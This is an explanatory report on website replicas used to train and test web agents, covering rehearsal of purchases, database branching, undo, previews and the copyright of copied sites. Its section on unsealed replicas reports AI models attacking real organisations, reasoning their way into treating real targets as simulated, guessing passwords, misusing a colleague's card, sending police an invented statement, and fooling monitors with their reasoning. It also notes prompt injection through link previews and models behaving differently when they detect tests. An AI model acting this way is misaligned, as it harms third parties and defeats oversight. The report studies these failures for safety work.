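A replica can leave out much of what makes live websites difficult, but only some of the omissions have a measured effect.

| Often missing from replicas | Evidence that it matters |
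|---|---|
| Bot checks | Strong: they blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in WebHarbor's tests |
| Changing content | Strong: 22% of WebVoyager tasks and 47% of the sampled Mind2Web tasks no longer worked as written |
| Logging in | Modest: success on WebArena fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points when agents had to log in |
| Manipulative or hostile pages | Strong evidence that they mislead agents, but not of their effect on ordinary live scores |
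| Pop-ups, adverts and delays | Plausible, but the training studies don't isolate it |
| Other users | Plausible for bookings and sales, but the training studies don't isolate it |

The figures for logging in come from WebHarbor, which ran four small models on WebArena with and without automatic login. This comparison is especially useful because only one thing changes. Researchers could run similar tests on WebForge, which already adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its sites, by switching these on and off.

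*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lists further omissions from its own test sites, including personal recommendations, services from other companies and content that loads late. WebHarbor replaces some interactive maps and live tickers with static versions. Whether these differences matter depends on the task. A static map is enough for an agent that only needs a station's address, but not for one that has to drag the map to find the nearest station.

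Other users matter most when something is scarce. On a typical replica, only the agent changes the data, so a free seat stays free until the agent takes it. On the railway's live site, someone else may buy the seat while the agent fills in the passenger's name. An agent that has never seen this happen may keep trying to buy the same seat, or accept a worse one without asking the user. A rebuilt site could include simulated customers who buy seats at random times.

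Hostile pages are a more serious omission because they can lead an agent to harm the user even when it completes its task. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research in which manipulative page designs steered agents more readily than they steered people. Lan and colleagues hid instructions in link previews, and the attack usually worked on a small model. An agent could get a perfect score on a replica without hostile pages and still be vulnerable to both. Researchers therefore have to add such pages to the replica or test for them separately. Awadallah and colleagues ran a separate test, using an internal set of prompts designed to get the agent to take harmful actions during a harmless task.

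## Can a task that changes something be tried on a replica first?

An agent can rehearse a purchase on a replica, show the user what would change, and then buy on the live site only what the user approved. This needs an up-to-date test copy from the site's owner, and few owners offer one. On most websites, agents have to rely on weaker substitutes, such as asking the user before the last click, cancelling afterwards, or having a language model predict what a click will do.

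### What each step needs from the site

1. The agent completes the task on a replica. The site has to offer a working copy with current prices and availability. The copy also needs the user's account details, because discounts and saved addresses affect the result.
2. Software compares the replica's records before and after, and lists the differences. It needs access to the replica's database, or a site that produces the list itself.
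3. The user approves the list, edits it or rejects it. The list has to include effects that the page doesn't show, such as a new newsletter subscription.
4. Software carries out the approved changes on the live site. The live site has to accept an order with conditions attached, and refuse it if they no longer hold.

The second step already works in research. FaraEnvs and WebHarbor compare databases this way to grade agents, and the same list could be shown to a user once someone turns the database rows into plain language.

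In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to the whole procedure. They cite the "dry runs" offered by the cloud provider AWS and by Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, which let a developer check whether a command would succeed without changing anything. Other services could offer dry runs to agents and return a preview for the user to approve. A dry run on the live system also avoids the problem of an outdated copy, because it uses current data.

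### Booking a flight

Suppose a user wants to fly from Berlin to Lisbon on 12 November with one bag and an aisle seat, for at most €250. At 10:00, the agent books the trip on the airline's test copy. The software lists these changes:

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order | None | One passenger, Berlin to Lisbon, 12 November, €184 |
| Bag | None | One, €30 |
| Seat 14C | Free | Sold, €12 |
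| Travel insurance | None | One policy, €19 |
| Card | No charge | Charge of €245 |

The agent has overlooked an insurance box that the site ticks by default. A spending limit of €250 wouldn't have blocked the charge, but the user sees the insurance in the list, removes it and approves the remaining €226 at 10:12.

By then the fare may have risen to €199, which makes the total €241, or another passenger may have taken seat 14C. If the fare changes at random, on average once every four hours, the chance that it changes within 12 minutes is 1 − *e*^(−0.2/4), or about 5%. If the user goes to bed and approves the booking eight hours later, the chance is 86%.

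The fix is to attach the approved terms to the order. The airline's server then sells the ticket only if the flight, passenger and extras match the list, seat 14C is free and the total is at most €226. It has to check the terms and record the sale as a single operation, so that no other sale can come in between. If a condition fails, nothing happens and the agent asks again. The user could also approve a range in advance, such as any aisle seat for up to €240. HTTP's If-Match header already allows conditional requests, but it only tests whether a record has changed at all, so even a €5 drop in the fare would stop the order.

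Without such a feature, the agent can read the total on the payment page just before it clicks. At the same rate of change, the chance that the fare changes in the three seconds between reading and clicking is only about 0.02%. The order should also carry a unique number. If the connection fails after payment and the agent tries again, the airline can recognise the repeat and won't sell a second ticket.

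The agent could also reserve first and ask the user afterwards. Where an order locks the seat before payment, as in the ticketing system described at the start, the user could decide while the lock lasts. This removes the risk of losing the seat, but the agent is then placing a real order on the live site instead of trying it on a replica. If agents abandoned 200 such orders a day after 15 minutes each, they would block seats for 50 hours in total.

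### Test modes and database branches

Payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal offer developers test environments that accept or decline made-up cards without moving any money. A shop can use one to test its checkout, but a visiting agent can't switch the shop's checkout into test mode. The test environment also covers only the payment, so the shop would still have to provide a copy of its catalogue and stock.

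A database branch could supply that copy. A branch is a separate version of a database that an agent can change without affecting the original. Many systems create branches by copy-on-write, where the branch shares unchanged data with the original and stores only what differs. An airline could therefore open a branch for each agent without duplicating millions of bookings.

Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, expect agents to use branches heavily. At the database company Neon, they observed that agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. In one of their examples, an agent has to find a new crew for a delayed flight. It could try several crews in parallel, each with dozens of updates to various databases, and present the options to a person to decide. The database would then discard every branch but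 one.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested several databases on tasks that involve trying many alternatives, and none could run all of the tasks at scale. Neon read and wrote data with almost no slowdown, but took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt created and switched branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Slow branching may not matter much for a user who rehearses one booking, but it does for an agent that explores thousands of alternatives, some of which last only milliseconds.

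The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of a booking, which is that other users change the database while the agent works. On a real airline's site, other customers might buy 40 seats between 10:00 and 10:12. The airline can't replace its live database with the agent's branch, because that would erase those 40 sales. It has to apply only the agent's changes and check them against the current data, which is the conditional order described earlier. Liu and colleagues write that reconciling many branches with the original and with each other will require new methods.

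### Undoing an action

Patil and colleagues mainly advocate checking an action's result after it has run. They argue that people find it easier to judge a result than to judge the code or command that will produce it. Their system, GoEX, therefore tries to pair each action with another that reverses it.

GoEX looks in a table for a known way to undo a request to an outside service. If it finds none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records in the table whether it worked. The researchers accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action. That is tolerable for a chat message but not for a large payment, so developers can restrict the agent to actions whose undo they have tested themselves.

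For databases, GoEX offers two methods. In the first, the model writes a command that reverses the change, and the system tests both the change and its reversal on a small invented database before touching the real one. In the second, the database keeps the change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back. The second method guarantees a clean reversal, but other users may have to wait until the user decides. A 12-minute wait for one customer's decision would be unacceptable on a busy booking site.

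When an action has no undo, GoEX limits the possible damage. The user might let the agent read email but not send it, or order a pizza but not contact the bank. GoEX gives the agent only the passwords for services that the user's request mentions, which it finds by searching the request for each service's name. This is crude because a request can mention a service without asking the agent to use it. The paper describes a working design but doesn't measure how often the undo actions succeed.

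OpenAI recommends limits for a similar reason. A company expects customers to sometimes mislead its support staff, so its software caps the refunds staff can give. A cap on an agent's spending likewise holds even if the agent has been misled.

How much a rehearsal adds depends on what the user can still do after the live action.

| Action | Can the user take it back? | Best time for the user to check |
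|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Yes, by deleting it | Afterwards |
| Placing an order with a cancellation period | Yes, until the deadline, possibly for a fee | Afterwards, well before the deadline |
| Sending a message | No, once somebody has read it, but the agent can delay it | While it waits in the outbox |
| Making a bank transfer | Often only with the help of the bank or the recipient | Before it leaves the account |

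Delaying the third kind of action can make it more like the first. A message held for ten minutes before it is sent is still a draft during that time. But this doesn't work for urgent messages, such as one about a meeting that starts in five minutes.

Many tasks mix these kinds. Suppose the user also wants a non-refundable hotel room in Lisbon, and the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours. The agent should book the flight first. If the hotel is full, the user can then cancel the flight, whereas booking the hotel first could leave the user with a room and no way to get there. Patil and colleagues suggest letting users demand all-or-nothing execution, in which a failure at any step reverses the earlier ones. A single database can guarantee this, but the airline and the hotel have separate databases, so the agent has to rely on the order of the steps instead.

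### Predicting what a click will do

A language model can also predict the result of an action without any copy of the site. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a system called WebDreamer that does this before every step. The agent proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. A model then describes in words what each remaining action *a* would change on the current page *o*, and scores the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent takes the action with the highest average score:

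*a*\* = arg maxₐ score(sim(*o*, *a*)).

When GPT-4o made the predictions, the success rate rose from 26% to 37% on 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. On 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, another test on live sites, it rose from 20.2% to 25.0%, a gain of only five tasks.

VisualWebArena is a set of self-hosted replicas, so the researchers could also compare prediction with actually trying each path and then resetting the site. The agent succeeded on 17.6% of tasks without looking ahead, 23.6% with predictions and 26.2% with real attempts. But real attempts took 749 to 972 seconds per task, compared with 179 to 234 for predictions, and they are impossible on a live shop, where nobody can reset an order.

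Predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one, because the model generated buttons that weren't on its own predicted page. A whole booking takes many more steps, so these predictions can help an agent choose its next click but can't replace a trial run of the purchase.

Several later systems develop the idea. *R-WoM* (2025) gives the predicting model relevant tutorials. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next state of the screen for each candidate action. *SafePred* (2026) checks for immediate and later harm, including obstacles the agent couldn't reverse. *SeerGuard* (2026) similarly checks for unsafe actions on phones before the agent takes them.

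### Would a perfect preview help?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested the best case, in which the previews of each action's result are accurate. Their agents worked on desktop software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose exact state the researchers could save and restore. At each step, the researchers' system tried three candidate actions, recorded the real screens that followed, and restored the machine. A model then saw these screens before choosing an action.

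With Qwen3-VL-32B, a mid-sized open model, previews two steps deep raised the success rate from 47.4% to 50.6% when the agent could take up to 50 steps. Previews one step deep didn't help. When the agent also had a tutorial for the task, it succeeded on 57.4% of tasks without previews and 57.5–58.0% with them. Written predictions in the style of WebDreamer didn't help even without a tutorial. WebDreamer's original results may differ because they came from a different model and from websites rather than desktop programs.

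The main problem was that the agents misread what they saw. Nguyen and colleagues had another model sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. Most often, the agent judged the task finished when it wasn't. It also frequently repeated an action whose preview showed that it would fail. The researchers tested only one family of models, and stronger ones may read previews better. They studied whether previews help an agent choose, not whether a person can spot a mistake in a list of changes. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on the agent alone to judge its own rehearsal.

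An accurate preview can also omit information that matters to the decision. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts a software update will install, but doesn't mention that its source is unverified. People judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models plausible, yet several of those models were bad at deciding whether to carry out an action, ask the user or block it.

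On a smaller set of 300 cases, GPT-5.6 would have carried out 27 of the 240 actions that it should have blocked or asked about, and Claude Opus 4.8 would have carried out 31. When the right decision was to ask, GPT-5.6 did so only 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 5%. The cases are artificial and the models ran with different settings, so these aren't failure rates for real use. But the results suggest that a predicted outcome is a poor basis for approval unless the user also sees where the file, price or request came from.

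### Copies, approvals and extra work

The lack of faithful test copies is the most serious obstacle. Hardly any sites in Cloudflare's scan even published a file that lists tools for agents, and offering a test copy takes far more work. A coding agent could build an unofficial copy, but mistakes like the missing confirmation screen in the rebuilt Meituan app would end up in the user's list of changes. Rehearsal is more realistic inside a company, which controls its own databases and can branch them, though a copy that isn't properly isolated could still send real emails.

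People may also approve changes without reading them. OpenAI has warned that users who see too many false alarms learn to click through them. To reduce needless questions, Awadallah and colleagues train their agent to recognise when it has to stop. They sort tasks into eight groups by whether the user has permitted the irreversible step, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. They discard training examples in which the agent goes ahead without the required approval.

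In one of these combinations, the user asks for a flight without details and adds, "You have my permission to submit the purchase." The agent is supposed to ask for the missing details and then buy, so the user has agreed to pay before anyone knows the price. If the agent rehearsed the task first, it would find the price and then ask the user to approve all the changes at once.

It isn't known whether users would read that request carefully. In the live-site tests by Awadallah and colleagues, software gives the same reply whenever the agent asks a question, so the scores don't measure how people decide. Adding fixed rules would be safer than depending on the user's attention alone. The rules can reject a list that contains a second ticket, an unrequested extra or a new recipient for a payment, so the user has to judge only what the rules can't.

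Trying a task on a replica first adds work but often doesn't double it, although WebDreamer's predictions made tasks take 2 to 2.8 times as long. In a full rehearsal, the agent searches and compares on the replica, so on the live site it only has to repeat the steps that worked. If it loads 30 pages in the rehearsal and 6 on the live site, it loads 36 in total, compared with 30 without the rehearsal. The live site serves 24 fewer pages, but its owner still pays for the 30 rehearsal pages if the replica runs on the owner's servers.

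A rehearsal is worthwhile if it costs less than *p* × *q* × *D*, where *p* is the chance of a mistake, *q* the share of mistakes that the rehearsal and approval catch, and *D* the damage from one mistake. If an agent has a 4% chance of wasting the whole fare on a non-refundable €226 ticket, and half of such mistakes are caught, the rehearsal saves €4.52 on average. That probably pays for several minutes of the agent's computing time. If the user can cancel for free within 24 hours and checks the confirmation that evening, a mistake does almost no damage, and the agent might as well book on the live site without a rehearsal.

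## What happens when a replica is not sealed off, or an agent misjudges whether it is in one?

Rehearsing in a replica is safe only if nothing the agent does there reaches the live site. Several security tests in 2026 did not meet this condition, and AI models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real organisations. Their task was to attack computers, so an agent practising ticket purchases would probably do far less damage. But the mistakes in the set-up were ordinary, and anyone building a replica of an online shop could make them too.

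### An exercise with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which a model must find secret text on another computer in a fictional scenario. Irregular, an outside testing company, provided the environment. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the computers online, and neither company noticed.

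Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems. These six runs, about one in 23,500, made up three incidents at three organisations. The rate would be different for another unsealed replica because it depends on how often a model has a reason to look outside it. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

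The exercises had other faults besides the open connection. The instructions didn't state which computers belonged to the exercise. In one exercise, the invented company had almost the same name as a real one. In another, the target computer shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. In the January run, the model accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to finish the exercise inside.

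Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a very similar case at OpenAI, whose models also had internet access by mistake in an Irregular test and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company. Isolation can also fail when it is in place. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

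### How the models responded to signs of reality

| Model | What it concluded about its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, after a brief suspicion that they were real | Continued until the session ended |
| Unreleased research model | Simulated at first, real later | Stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Continued until it had used up its token budget |

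Early on, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then wrongly decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Its harmful software later ran on 15 outside computers.

The models recognised evidence of real systems more often when they saw each result on its own. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the run, one at a time, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was deliberately testing whether the internet was real.

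In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly by the models' false belief that nothing was real, and called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it withdrew that explanation for relying too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the testing companies' role and says the model simply believed a false statement. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real.

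### Does a false statement about isolation make an agent careless?

An agent that believes nothing is real will think it can't harm anyone. It may also infer that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, which would be correct if the network were sealed.

Falsely telling an agent that it is offline can also be worse than telling it nothing, because later evidence that it is online will be less likely to convince it. For example, an agent told that it is offline might start out thinking there is a 1% chance that it is online. If it then finds a sign that is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, its estimate rises only to about 5%. An agent that was told nothing and started at 50% would rise to about 83% on the same evidence.

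Anthropic tested how much the models' beliefs mattered by resuming saved runs partway through, after changing what the model had read or thought. The strongest evidence that beliefs mattered came from the research model. From the point where it had originally recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop may have been lucky. It backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, 14% of the time with a neutral opening, and never with a statement that the situation was simulated.

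Mythos 5 fits this pattern less well. When signs that the target was real were added just before it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

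In one replay, Mythos 5 also put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when the researchers asked why it was continuing despite that chance. It seems to have revised its estimate to suit its plan, which would mean that it wasn't misled only by its instructions.

Opus 4.7 responded more to whether access was permitted than to whether the site was real. It acted against the real company's site in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the site. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The false statement may still have contributed, since Opus 4.7 treated the site as part of the exercise partly because it could reach the site.

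The prompts in all four incidents contained the false statement, so there are no matching runs without it. Honest instructions alone wouldn't be enough. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and deliberately gave them internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends replacing the claim "You do not have internet access" with the instruction "You should not access the internet". This small change is sensible because the instruction still gives the agent a reason to stop if someone has left the connection open, when the claim would be false.

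### When an agent recognises a test

Even a sealed replica can give misleading results if the agent recognises it as a replica. The agent may behave better than it would on a live site because it expects to be graded, or behave worse because it expects no real consequences.

Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they detect a test, but doesn't measure how often this happens. In the closest experiment it reports, researchers paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer.

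Anthropic recreated the security exercise on a simulated internet where the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Another AI system simulated the environment and tried to provoke misconduct. The researchers counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into somebody else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

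In every harmful run, the model had described something in its surroundings as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people or accounts it met were bots or actors. Because the models were right that these things were fake, the percentages are a poor estimate of what they would do on live systems.

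But this is only partly reassuring. Suppose an agent behaves recklessly only when it thinks it is in a replica. Its rate of reckless behaviour on live sites is then

*q* × *h*,

where *q* is the chance that it mistakes a live site for a replica, and *h* is the chance that it behaves recklessly when it does. If *q* is one in 1,000 and *h* is 30%, three in 10,000 live sessions go wrong. A replica can help to estimate *h*, but it can't measure *q*, because an agent that takes a replica for a replica has made no mistake. The Mythos 5 run suggests that *q* may also be higher when an agent is stuck and the belief would let it continue.

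Practice on imitation websites might increase *q*. Anthropic found that in about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused it because the site or app was fake. The model guessed passwords and reset other people's accounts, and in one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's card. Many of these tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations biases models towards assuming they are in one when unsure, but it hasn't shown this, and the behaviour became rarer as training went on.

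Builders of replicas can avoid rewarding agents that break into other people's accounts. WebHarbor's checks require that nothing unrelated to the task has changed in the database, so they should catch an agent that resets somebody else's password. They wouldn't catch an agent that guesses a password and then only reads data, so scoring also has to take into account how the agent completed the task.

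### What a sealed replica needs

**The network has to block access, because instructions become less effective during a long run.** When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The three runs that Anthropic studied most closely lasted about 1,300 to 2,100 actions each, so a sentence in the opening prompt is not a reliable safeguard.

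Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default, except for a connection to the model itself, and to verify the block before every evaluation. One simple check is to try to contact one's own server from inside the replica and confirm that nothing arrives. The block has to cover all the agent's tools, including any fetch tool that runs on the AI company's servers.

**Invented names must not match real ones.** Searching for an invented company name before using it helps, but somebody may register the name later. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for testing, so no real website can have one. Neither precaution works for replicas that imitate real websites on purpose. An agent that leaves WebHarbor's copy of Airbnb and looks for Airbnb elsewhere will find the real company, so such a replica needs its own address lookup that never returns the address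 of an outside server.

**The replica has to answer requests for missing pages itself.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases where models submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they shouldn't have. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an agent that was given a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the agent closed it by accident, and the agent submitted the real form instead. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission on a live form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

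A replica should respond to any address it doesn't have with a local page explaining that the content is unavailable. The agent also needs a way to give up. When Anthropic offered the research model a command to end a broken task without a penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Checking beforehand that each task is possible would prevent many of these situations.

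**Someone has to read the logs to catch these incidents promptly.** Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. A letter from US members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, had already criticised the company for taking about three months to notice the April incident. In July, Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen live pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal, the police flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later.

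Since then, Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the company says it has moved some public tests to offline versions and rebuilt others so their tasks don't reach live sites.

An AI monitor can read far more logs than people can, but the agent's explanations may persuade it too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the same monitor detected the research model's attack only from what that model wrote about the harm, so hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. A sealed replica's network log is much easier to judge, because any request to anything outside the replica is an error. Software can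 end the run immediately, regardless of where the agent thought it was.

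## Who may copy a website for agents, and who bears the cost?

Even a sealed replica may contain text, pictures or designs that its maker had no permission to copy. Stored pages raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Existing copyright rules for caches are a poor fit for the pages AI companies store. Publishers paid per fetch earn very little when one fetch serves hundreds of answers.

### The American rule for caches

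Storing a web page means copying it, and copying protected text normally requires the owner's permission. Copyright covers wording, pictures and code, but not facts. A chatbot that tells a passenger when a train leaves probably copies nothing protected, but the AI company still copied the page when it stored it.

US copyright law has a safe harbour for caches, under which a company owes no damages if it meets certain conditions. Section 512(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* covers material stored temporarily and automatically for users who request it from the original site. Courts can still order the company to stop in some cases. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability for System Caching*, requires the company to prove that it qualifies.

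A CDN can meet the conditions fairly easily. The AI services that Chen and colleagues tested would struggle with most of them.

| What the cache has to do | What the AI services do |
|---|---|
| Pass on the page without changing its content | Extract some of the text and write an answer from it |
| Follow the site's standard rules for updating copies | Mostly ignore Cache-Control |
| Leave alone technology that reports back to the site, such as a visit counter | Send the site nothing when they reuse a copy |
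| Give the copy only to users who have met the site's conditions, such as a fee | Share copies between customers |
| Remove pirated material on notice, once the original site has removed it | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues found that, for public pages that set a time limit for reuse, 76% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the limit. An AI company might have a defense, because the updating rules don't apply if a site uses them to prevent or unreasonably impair caching. The company might use that argument against a newspaper that marks every page no-store, but it would be much weaker against a railway that asks caches to refresh its timetable every ten minutes.

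The last condition covers only material that somebody put online without the copyright owner's permission. A railway therefore can't use it to withdraw its own outdated page and has to rely on the updating rules instead.

The more basic problem is that section 512(b) assumes a user who asks for a page and receives that page. A chatbot's user asks a question, the model often chooses which pages to read, and the user receives new text. A company outside the safe harbour needs another defence, but it hasn't necessarily infringed copyright.

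### Google's cached links

The main precedent is *Blake A. Field VS Google, Inc* (2006), which concerned the "Cached" links that Google used to show beside its search results. Each link opened Google's stored copy of a page. Blake Field, a lawyer and author, created 51 works in three days, published them on his website and demanded $2.55 million from Google for copying them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ruled for Google on every point.

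The court held that the user who clicked the link made the copy, because Google's computers only responded automatically. It also accepted four defences in case that holding was wrong. Field had given Google an implied licence, since he knew that a "no-archive" tag would remove the link and chose not to use one. He also couldn't sue over the result because he had encouraged Google to rely on his silence. Google's copying was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Finally, section 512(b) barred damages.

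Most of this reasoning helps an AI company less than it helped Google. A model that selects pages and writes an answer does more than respond to a click. The implied licence depended on a widely known tag that Google obeyed, and a publisher that marks a page no-store has not agreed to storage. A publisher that knows about the practice and sets no restriction is in a weaker position to object. Similarly, the Association of Research Libraries (2007) considered libraries' defences for archiving websites strongest where a site has no tag against storage.

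Fair use is harder to predict. The court relied partly on the fact that Google showed its copies without adverts, with two links to the original and a notice that the page might be out of date. It also saw no evidence that people read the copies instead of visiting Field's site, or that anyone would pay for a licence to show them. But AI answers do replace visits. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. A market for access has also developed. In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced a system that lets sites charge AI crawlers.

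Field also challenged only the copies that users opened, not those that Google made when it first crawled his site. A publisher suing an AI company would probably challenge both.

### The European exception and the Like Company case

The EU has no general fair use doctrine. Its Information Society Directive of 2001 permits temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. Their only purpose must be to let an intermediary transmit material through a network or to enable a lawful use. According to the directive's preamble, caching can qualify if the intermediary doesn't modify the information or interfere with accepted technology for measuring its use.

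These conditions resemble the American ones, and AI services have the same difficulty meeting them. If a company keeps a copy for three days and uses it to answer paying customers, the copy doesn't look transient, and each use saves the company money.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, is now considering a related case that began when the press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary. The court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes a chatbot that displayed text partly identical to the publisher's website. According to Courthouse News, the publisher's example was Gemini's answer about a Hungarian singer who planned to build a dolphin aquarium near Lake Balaton.

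Google invokes the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. It also argues that Gemini generates its answers without storing or retrieving copies of the articles. A service that can be shown to answer from stored pages couldn't easily argue that.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press publications may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert. The judges are still deliberating and don't have to follow his opinion. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the complaint by the publisher, Like Company, plausible but urged caution. Even a clear victory for Like Company might not help a railway or a shop, because EU law gives press publishers a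 special right that other website owners don't have.

### United Airlines and "Fly Unified"

In the summer of 2025, lawyers at United Airlines noticed an almost perfect copy of the airline's website, including its name, logo and booking menus. A start-up called AGI had built it to train agents. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, United sent a takedown notice for copyright infringement, and AGI's founder, Div Garg, renamed the site "Fly Unified" and removed the logo.

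AGI has also imitated Amazon as "Omnizon", Airbnb as "Staynb" and Gmail as "Go Mail". AGI says its developer kit, which includes such replicas, is free and open source. Two other start-ups, Plato and Matrices, also build replicas for AI companies. Garg's reason for using replicas is that a real site would block thousands of agents practising at once. Site owners who block agents therefore give developers a reason to copy their sites.

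United's notice was about copyright, but renaming the copy and removing the logo mainly address a trade mark complaint. A website's owner could raise at least three separate objections, and resolving one doesn't resolve the others.

**Trade mark** law protects customers from confusion about who they are dealing with. Some start-ups advertise their replicas to AI companies by putting them on the public internet, and a passenger could have mistaken the first version of AGI's site for United's. A sealed replica that only agents visit is unlikely to confuse any customer, even if it shows the original site's logo.

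**Copyright** risk depends on what the builder copied. A coding agent that works from screenshots writes new code, so it doesn't copy the site's program, but it may reproduce photographs, text, icons or a distinctive design. American copyright doesn't protect a method of operation, so anyone can build a form that asks for two cities and a date. Recorded sites carry the most risk because they contain the original pages, images and scripts. The invented sites that Kar and colleagues generated carry much less. Releasing a copy under an open-source licence doesn't remove the risk, because a start-up can license only what it owns.

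**Terms of use** fall under contract law and can apply even where copyright doesn't. Recording a site or letting a coding agent explore it requires automated visits to the live version, which sites such as Amazon and Airbnb often bar. A builder who works only from published screenshots may never have accepted the terms.

Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the newspaper that training on such replicas could violate copyright, but that courts may eventually permit it. The replica takes no customers from United, since nobody can fly on a practice ticket, and this helps the builders' legal case. But AI companies pay start-ups for these sites, so an airline could argue that it has lost the chance to sell an official practice copy.

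A copy causes more direct trouble when it takes real orders. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping* describes small shops that Amazon's tool included without asking. Hitchcock Paper, a Virginia company, found out when customers ordered a stress ball that it doesn't sell. Shops that wanted to leave had to email Amazon and wait. Amazon had itself sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shopped on Amazon's site.

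### One cent per fetch

Suppose a newspaper charges AI companies one cent each time they fetch an article. People ask an AI service 200 questions an hour about that article, and the service fetches it twice an hour. The newspaper earns two cents for 200 answers. If the service fetched the article for every question, the newspaper would earn two dollars.

The loss depends on how popular the page is and how long the service keeps it. With *L* questions an hour, a copy kept for *T* hours and a price of *p* per fetch, the average payment per answer is

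*p* / (1 + *LT*),

under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of stale answers. The table shows what a page earns per day at one cent per fetch.

| Questions about the page | No storage | Copy kept for 30 minutes | Copy kept for 24 hours |
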